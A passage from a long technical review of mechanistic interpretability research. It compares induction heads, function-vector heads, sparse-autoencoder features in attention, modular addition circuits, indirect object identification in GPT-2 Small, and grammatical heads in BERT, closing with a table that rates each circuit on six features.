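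The result shows that the heads need to attend to those positions, but it does not show that they do induction there. Among other things, the block stops the final colon from attending to the labels that followed earlier colons. Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so the same block would disable them too.

The studies also used different tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the model had to choose between "Foo" and "Bar", which were both in the prompt. Todd and colleagues call a task extractive if the answer is in the prompt and abstractive if the model has to produce something new, such as "Cairo". Yin and Steinhardt used both kinds. A mechanism that finds and copies tokens has an obvious use in extractive tasks but not in abstractive ones, so some of the disagreement could come from averaging over tasks that need different mechanisms.

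### Training a model not to copy

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token that induction could have predicted. For example, if "cat sat" has already occurred and "cat" appears again, the model still reads a second "sat" after it but isn't trained to predict it. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. The researchers call the method Hapax, after the term linguists use for words that occur only once in a text.

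The change greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random tokens with 94% accuracy, and the Hapax model with 13%. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random also reached 94%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop. Over the course of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the Hapax model.

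If few-shot learning depended on strong induction heads, the Hapax model should have been much worse at it. The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance, and a model could copy it. In a second test, the researchers made sure the right answer never appeared in the examples.

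| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34, answer not in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Classifying passages | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Classifying passages, answer not in the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Overall, the Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one, and it did better on antonyms, synonyms and word forms. It was much worse at classifying passages, where the ordinary model seems to have relied heavily on labels in the examples. In the sentiment task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 65% to 3% when the right label was missing from the examples. The Hapax model was also much worse at most extractive tasks. It correctly gave the first of three listed words 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. Copying therefore matters much more for some few-shot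 tasks than for others.

The second test probably favors the Hapax model. Training removed the reward for copying, but it also gave the model a reason to avoid copying. Among the tokens that still counted, the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one was never the right answer, so the model could improve by avoiding it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that induction would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model. A model that avoids the answers in the examples has an advantage on the second test, because the right answer is never among them. The first test is fairer, and it still shows no general loss of few-shot ability.

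The experiment is also evidence against a strict version of the stepping-stone conjecture, in which function-vector heads can develop only after the usual sudden appearance of strong induction heads. In the second test, the two models acquired their abilities at about the same time, and the Hapax model developed function-vector heads and heads that copy meanings despite having few strong induction heads. Induction may still play a smaller role, because the Hapax model retained some prefix matching.

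Removing induction completely was difficult. In earlier attempts, Şahin and colleagues penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern during training, but the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. When they reset the weights of any head that became an induction head, the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Copying evidently helps so much in predicting ordinary text that a model will learn another way to do it, so the researchers changed the loss instead.

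The token-loss difference rose sharply in the ordinary model and got worse during training in the Hapax model. By this measure alone, the Hapax model would have seemed to be failing to learn from context. The researchers then recalculated the difference using only texts in which induction could not predict either the 50th or the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models had similar scores. This is the clearest evidence that the jump mostly reflects copying. Induction heads explain much of the jump, but it does not mark the point at which a model becomes able to learn tasks in general.

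The main comparison used one training run for each method, but two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Accuracy was low on many tasks (about 4–6% for translation in the main models), so the experiment cannot show whether stronger models could also do without induction heads. In a stricter version, the researchers also left out tokens that resembled a copyable one, which removed 52.5% of the training tokens. That model's accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, but it is unclear how much of the fall came from less copying and how much from the loss of other training signal.

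### Induction on the class of an example

Researchers in this dispute have so far treated induction heads and function-vector heads as competing explanations. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a mechanism that doesn't fit neatly into either category. They studied how three models with 3–4 billion parameters classify sentences when the labels are invented words. A prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label.

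About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) into the residual stream at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels whose stored class matches. This resembles the two-head account, with a sentence's class in place of the preceding token. Gao and Gao therefore describe the later heads as, in effect, "induction heads keyed on a class".

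They tested the two halves of this account separately. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt for Qwen3-4B, the right answer changed, and 86% of the effect passed through the values at the label positions in layers 21–29. When they instead replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, most of the effect passed through the keys at those positions. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect. These results are what one would expect if the heads match on the class and copy the label.

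Removing twenty of the later heads together reduced the model's preference for the right label by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. So at least one kind of few-shot learning seems to work by matching and copying, although the heads match something more abstract than a token.

Whether induction heads drive this kind of few-shot learning depends on what counts as an induction head. Gao and Gao's heads follow a version of the induction rule, but they need not score highly on repeated random tokens, so selecting heads by that test might miss many of them. The function-vector score could miss them too, because it uses a head's average output over many prompts. If a head copies "foo" for half of the sentences and "bar" for the other half, its average output would favour neither.

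## One head with several jobs, one job spread over many heads

Most of the studies described so far score every attention head for some job and then remove the heads with the highest scores. This method assumes that each head has one job and that each job belongs to a few heads, but neither assumption is safe in larger models. A head may do several unrelated things, only one of which is measured by its induction score. Many heads may also share a job, so that no single head's score reveals it. Some researchers have therefore stopped treating the head as the basic unit of explanation and look for smaller units, called features, inside the heads' outputs.

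### Superposition in attention outputs

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for something about the text, such as "this is a question". According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

Suppose two heads each write a single number, and together they have to represent three features:

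F1 = (1, 0), F2 = (−0.5, 0.87), F3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the feature's direction with the output and ignoring negative results. If only F1 is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only F1 registers. If F1 and F2 are both active, the output is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features register, but at half strength.

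The first head contributes to all three features, so on its own it seems to have three unrelated jobs. It also writes the same number for F2 as for F3, so a researcher who studied only that head could not tell those two features apart.

Real heads have more room than this. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 dimensions, so it can write its output for different jobs in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart without help from another head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron cannot do this because it writes in only one direction. A head with several jobs is therefore not in itself evidence of superposition.

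Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time:

z ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here z is the activation, b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how active that feature is. Most of the f_i are zero. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and try to name what those texts have in common.

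Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to attention. They took each head's weighted average of values, before the multiplication by W_O, and joined the averages of all the heads in a layer end to end. In GPT-2 Small, this gives a vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. The autoencoder can then find features that several heads write together, which it would miss if it saw one head at a time. Each direction d_i also splits into twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of head k in feature i is

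h_ik = ‖d_ik‖ / Σ_j ‖d_ij‖

In most layers, about 15 to 20 features were active at a time, and the researchers could interpret around 80% of those they sampled. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, depending on the layer, relative to setting the output to zero. That baseline is easy to beat, so the features leave out something that affects the model's predictions.

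### Telling two induction heads apart

Large models have many induction heads that seem to duplicate one another. GPT-2 Small has two in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features in which each head had the largest share. Head 5.1's features mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in A B C … A B. This suggested that 5.1 specialises in long matches and 5.5 in short ones.

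They tested the idea without the autoencoder. On random tokens with only one matching token, head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction would predict, and head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there. With two or more matching tokens, head 5.1's attention to the predicted token rose above 0.7. They then took long matches from real text and replaced the second A with a random token, which left only B to match. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

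The usual test on repeated random tokens would not have revealed the difference, because both kinds of head score well on it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found induction heads that match longer passages in a two-layer model, but both of that model's induction heads did this. In GPT-2 Small, the heads have different functions, and each function can still be described in one sentence. This doesn't explain every case of apparent duplication, since several heads in Singh and colleagues' small model did seem to do the same thing.

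### How many heads have only one job?

Kissane and colleagues then inspected the top ten features of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small.

| Top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 10% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 3% |
| More mixed | 118 | 82% |

"Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders" concludes that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do more than one job. To check one case, the researchers ablated each head in layer 10 on two artificial tasks: copying a digit from earlier in the text, and continuing the string of random-looking characters at the end of a web link. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

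The 90% is a rough estimate because it depends on what counts as related. The ten main features of head 5.10 all raise the probability of words that suit the current topic. The annotator counted this as several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated, but one could equally say that the head has one job, tracking the topic. Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has more than one job. They also acknowledge that they may have missed patterns that unite a head's features, so the true share could be lower.

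Nick Cammarata made a similar point about neurons in the October 2026 essay behind the 70% figure for GPT-2 XL. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and was long a textbook example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he describes a language-model neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web links and to some Bengali. When decoded, the links also contained words with "pr". Cammarata concludes that neurons that seem to have many meanings often just haven't been explained well. Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

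Cammarata's argument may not carry over to attention heads, which can use separate directions for separate jobs. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, that seems to have three jobs. It attends from the end of a split word to its beginning (from "ability" to "interpret"), from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1, and from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters for the three cases, so the cases differ in what the head computes as well as in how people would describe them.

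### Breaking attention scores into pairs of features

The features in a head's output describe what the head writes but not why it attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied that second question, also in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that the vector at position i becomes a sum of features:

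x_i = Σ_s a_s(i) v_s + bias + error

Here v_s is the direction of feature s, and a_s(i) is how active it is at position i. Substituting this into the attention score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j gives a term for every pair of features:

score_ij = Σ_s Σ_t a_s(i) a_t(j) v_sᵀ W_QK v_t + terms with the bias or the error

The derivation of the two-head account used the same step, but with only four terms. One hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 terms, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

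Researchers also need to know which heads to look at. If two features are several layers apart, information can travel from one to the other through many sequences of heads. With twelve heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible sequences through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by identifying features at every layer, so that only single heads lie between one set of features and the next.

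The induction example was the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". A previous analysis had shown only that the model copied the name from the first sentence. The new method showed that the heads responsible attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. Heads earlier in the model supply the information that Sally is an aunt by attending from "Sally" back to "Aunt". The attention scores of these earlier heads came mainly from feature pairs that combine "first name" at "Sally" with "title before a name" at "Aunt".

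This is still K-composition, since one group of heads writes information at "Sally" and a later group uses it to find that position. But the later heads match on a description, not on a token as in the two-head account. The earlier heads also differ from an ideal previous-token head, which attends one position back whatever the words are. That difference may be smaller than it looks, because the analysis left out positional information. The researchers add that the heads probably do other things on other texts.

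To test the explanation, researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used it to calculate their attention. The model then predicted typical names for aunts instead of "Sally", so it could still predict the right type of name but could no longer find the specific one.

A second example shows why even this account is too simple. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the text ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model has to add "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed strongly to the score:

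| At the final "Mary" | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | Weak | Strong |

If the head made only one comparison, each entry would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Two strong entries on the diagonal would then require strong entries in the other two cells. Those are weak, so the head makes at least two independent comparisons and adds the results. One is ordinary induction, and the other matches a kind of person. Kamath and colleagues call even this "a dramatic oversimplification", because several other pairs contributed.

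The method leaves three parts of the computation largely unexplained. The first is competition between positions. A head's attention to "Sally" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and the method does not automatically identify which ones matter. The second is the effect of position. If the text mentioned two aunts, the model might need to favour the more recent one. The third is whatever the autoencoders fail to capture. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found heads that attend to an answer because it carries a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because much of the relevant input was in the error terms.

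### When other heads take over

To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate by starting to attend to it. In support of this, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

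This differs from having several heads that always do the same job. A compensating head may contribute little in a normal run and become important only after another head is damaged. Ablating one head at a time will then make each look unimportant, even if together they are essential. Pattern-preserving ablations, like the main ones Olsson and colleagues used, block this compensation, but they do not measure what the model would lose without the head.

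Compensation also makes it unclear which heads belong to a circuit. In the two-layer model, a researcher could list the induction heads and the heads that feed them. If a dozen later heads can take over in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a list of the active heads describes how the model produced "Sally" this time, but not why that ability is so hard to remove. Kamath and colleagues left a closer study of compensation for later.

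### Do smaller units make heads readable again?

The best argument for features is that they can make a vague description definite. Luger and colleagues found an induction head that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". No token repeats, so the original rule does not apply. But the largest pair of features combines "'ea' sound at the end of a line" with "line break after an 'ee' sound". The head then copies the line break exactly as a literal induction head would. Only the matching is loose, and the features specify what counts as similar in this case.

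Features can also show that a plausible guess is wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others do so if they clash. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one might expect. Making "yellow" look like "red" to the heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

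The drawback of features is that they can break up a rule that was already simple. In a small two-layer model called GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that means "'board' comes next by induction". When the model predicts "board" after "chalk", the feature is active only if "chalkboard" has already appeared. About 94% of the variation in the feature comes from a single induction head. But "board" is only one token. The researchers found 586 features that drew mainly on the same head, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 other features. The single rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] covers all 450.

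Luger and colleagues trace this to the design of the methods. Each autoencoder feature writes in a single direction, but the ability to copy any token requires many directions. Multitoken transcoders, another method from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, have the same limitation. Each of their features can combine the attention patterns of several heads, which helps with jobs that heads share, but they still divide copying into many features. Luger and colleagues think some behaviours may be impossible to reduce to a few simple directions, even with the right units.

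*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to make the long list of a head's behaviors useful by describing the head's computation as a weighted sum of rules. Each rule matches a pattern of features in the text and raises or lowers the likelihood of an output feature. A person can read each rule, but understanding the head also requires knowing how the rules add up. Elhage and colleagues had much the same difficulty with their enormous tables for one-layer models.

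A list of readable examples also doesn't necessarily predict what happens on the next one. Judging from its features, the head that handles split years should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried them all in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed.

Another head in the same model seemed to attend to the item in a list that did not belong. In 185 sentences that wrongly included one foreign city among a country's cities, it attended more to the foreign city than to any other city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, where some examples had nothing to do with places and in others all the places belonged together. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does.

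Features seem more useful for explaining why a head attended to a particular token than for describing what the head does in general. Induction heads in small models are unusual in that researchers can do both.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Researchers have had trouble finding jobs that are unreadable in any one head and become clear only across several. Luger and colleagues suspect that such jobs exist but know of "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Kissane and colleagues found a feature for questions beginning with "Which" that drew on three heads, each accounting for more than 10% of its variation. But they did not show that the heads were unreadable individually, and all three may have been copying the same information from "Which".

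Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, which is old and weak, and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. Luger and colleagues have also put online their visualisations of every head in Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google. Other researchers can use these to look for similar heads, though the published case studies are all from Haiku.

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Only one of the six approaches in their survey aims for a complete mechanistic understanding. They also list problems with sparse autoencoders that affect the choice of units. A feature may split into several narrower ones, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. If the units depend on the autoencoder's training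 run, it is harder to argue that they are the model's own.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models fully into parts that people can understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift mainly to present needs. Models' written reasoning may reveal less as they solve more problems without writing it out, and models have already behaved in unwanted ways that need investigating. To learn why a model took a particular action, an investigator may need only a partial explanation of that case, which is what features are best at providing.

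Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether smaller units can replace heads. They suggest finding weights for three separate heads, each doing one of the jobs of the three-job head, and checking whether the three together reproduce the original head's output.

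## Three other circuits compared on the same conditions

Three other well-studied circuits have only some of the six features that might explain why induction heads were readable. One adds numbers, one chooses between two names in a sentence, and one follows grammar.

### Adding numbers on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this kind of addition, called modular addition, with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network has four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

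The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. Since it represents an angle by its cosine and sine, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

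cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the 12-hour clock, each hour is worth 30°, and the sum 10 + 3 works like this:

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Sum, from the identities | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |

An angle of 30° corresponds to one o'clock, which is the right answer. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

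The neighbouring answers score nearly as high as the right one, and with 113 numbers the gap would be much smaller. The network therefore uses several clocks at once, each moving by a different angle per number. If a second clock moves by 150° per number, the right answer scores 1 on it too, but 0 and 2 score −0.87. When the network adds the two clocks' scores, the right answer gets 2 and every other answer gets at most 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five clocks, which they call key frequencies.

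The evidence for this account is very strong. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it sharply. The idealised description therefore performed better than the network itself, whereas the simple account of induction heads recovered only part of their contribution.

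The circuit has far more than two parts, but they are easy to sort. Most neurons each belong to a single frequency, and the circuit does the same computation for each frequency with a different angle. Two of the attention heads help multiply the cosines and sines, and the other two just strengthen the input.

The sudden jump in test accuracy seems to have contributed little to this success. Nanda and colleagues read the algorithm from the finished network, then used it to study the network's training. The circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers. When the researchers trained on 60% or more of the pairs, training and test loss fell together, but the networks still learned the same algorithm.

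The loss of a two-layer attention-only model fell abruptly when it was trained to predict repeated sequences, the task that induction heads solve. Every training step used new sequences, so there was nothing to memorise. The sudden appearance of induction heads therefore has a different cause from the delayed jump in modular addition.

### Another way to add

Similar networks can learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method above Clock and describe an alternative called Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, as does the midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line.

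Unlike Clock, Pizza can't distinguish sums using a single circle when the numbers being added are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network therefore uses several circles, on which different pairs are opposite each other. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 33% when only one circle was kept and 91% when three were kept.

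The Clock and Pizza algorithms can both answer every question correctly, so testing accuracy doesn't distinguish them, even on every possible input. But a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, is less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. In the Pizza network, a formula that includes this effect explained 99% of the variation in the logits from one circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

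Zhong and colleagues found that whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on its architecture. Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which the MLP layer can easily compute. Networks with weakened attention or wider layers therefore tended to learn Pizza.

Many networks learned neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles. In networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained. The team varied the strength of attention from none to normal, so these percentages don't describe ordinary transformers. Nanda and colleagues, who kept attention at full strength, found some version of Clock in every network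 that trained with weight decay and generalised.

The two algorithms may also be more alike than their names suggest. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to share a common geometry, in which Pizza's disc is a flattened torus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that these networks share one abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

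Modular multiplication shows how much readability can depend on the researcher's tools. Earlier analyses had found that networks trained to multiply used all frequencies at once, which suggested a much messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of mathematical transform. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the same networks turned out to use only a few frequencies, and their algorithm was again addition on a clock.

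### Choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The rule is to predict the name that has appeared only once, which is as simple as the induction rule. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names, or odds of about 35 to 1.

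To find the circuit, the researchers started from the logits and worked backwards. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only on the direct path to the component they were studying. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that head mattered to that component. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
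|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record "John" at the position after the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
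| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

An induction head doing its usual job would promote "went", the token after the first "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the S-inhibition heads misleading information. Reversing only the position information reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. Keeping the positions but randomising the names reduced it only to 2.45. The position information came mainly from the induction and duplicate-token heads.

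Two of the four induction heads clearly match and copy on repeated random tokens, while the attention of the other two is "fuzzy". The researchers did not check the weights for matching and copying, as Elhage and colleagues had, and did not work out how an induction head conveys a position.

The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. More surprisingly, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against "Mary", and one of them began to support it.

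### What the 87% figure means

When Wang and colleagues replaced the other attention heads with averages, the 26 heads in the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. This isn't directly comparable with the lower figures for induction heads, because it tests whether the listed heads can do the task, not whether a written description of each head could replace it. They also left the MLP layers running, and the model prefers the wrong name if all of these except the first are removed.

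Their own tests revealed gaps in the circuit. Removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model usually had about the same effect, but a search for bad cases found sets that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, almost as large as the original logit difference.

The 87% also depends on the test method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices, such as removing connections instead of whole heads, or using activations from another sentence instead of averages. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit gave a median well above 100%.

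The score even depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. If one calculates the percentages first, they are 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found that scores also varied widely between sentences in the real circuit, so a circuit can have a good average score and still match the model poorly on many sentences.

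Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences where the stated rule should fail. Some sentences added "Mary was happy" before "John gave", so that both names appeared twice, and others mentioned Mary a third time.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
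|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. Removing everything outside the circuit blocks all routes into the duplicate-token and induction heads except the one from the last "John", so the circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too and always suppresses "John". The full model doesn't have this restriction, yet it still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time when both names appeared twice, which the stated rule doesn't explain.

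The list of heads held up better than the rule. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found the same heads with some extra connections. So Wang and colleagues seem to have identified the right heads, at least for this family of sentences, but described their function too narrowly.

Other models may divide the work differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer from one sentence into another. GPT-2 Small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two. With a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two and others three. In one, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

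*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) suggests that models that look different head by head may still look alike in a more abstract description, as with Clock and Pizza. It compares six models, including versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen, by the directions in their activations that carry the answer. Reversing those directions reversed the answer in all six.

### Grammar in BERT

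The last circuit is nearly the reverse of the name circuit, because its effect on the loss is obvious but nobody has explained step by step how it works. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023; not the Chen, Luo and Pan who traced induction heads to training examples) studied BERT, a twelve-layer Google model from 2018 that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

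Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Researchers can measure this by choosing the best head for each type of relation and counting how many of the links in its attention match a standard grammatical analysis.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The match with grammar rose sharply at the start of this drop. Slightly later, the model got much better at a test of choosing grammatical sentences over similar ungrammatical ones. The event is at least as easy to see as the small bump that accompanies induction heads.

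The researchers then intervened in training by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages this attention, and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps the results were as follows:

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
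| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Discouraging the pattern prevented the usual jump in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the model needs the pattern to learn grammar. Ablating a finished model can't test this. Encouraging the pattern, however, did not improve grammar and made the model worse at almost everything else. The runs whose attention matched grammar best also did not have the best language abilities. The model may need some grammatical attention but not benefit from more.

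We know that a head links "nests" to "builds", but not how it finds "builds", what information it copies, or what later layers do with it. For induction heads, researchers answered those questions by analysing the matrices for matching and copying. Chen and colleagues note that attention is not guaranteed to show how information flows through a network. The added term also penalises all attention between linked words, whatever its purpose, so the experiment shows that the model needs this attention but doesn't identify a mechanism.

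The test on repeated random tokens also has no obvious counterpart here. Random text has no grammar, and in real text, grammatically linked words tend to be close together and related in meaning. A head that uses distance or meaning could therefore match the grammatical analysis fairly well without following a grammatical rule.

### Which features seem to matter

The table compares all four circuits on the six features.

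| Feature | Induction heads, two-layer model | Modular addition | Indirect object | Grammar in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in one sentence | Yes | Yes, with some trigonometry | Yes, but the model departs from it | Only for where heads attend |
| Two heads | Nearly | No, hundreds of neurons | No, 26 heads | No |
| Sudden appearance | Yes | Sudden jump, gradual circuit | Unknown | Yes |
| Visible effect on loss | Small bump | Large, on test pairs | None known | Steep drop |
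| Simple model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
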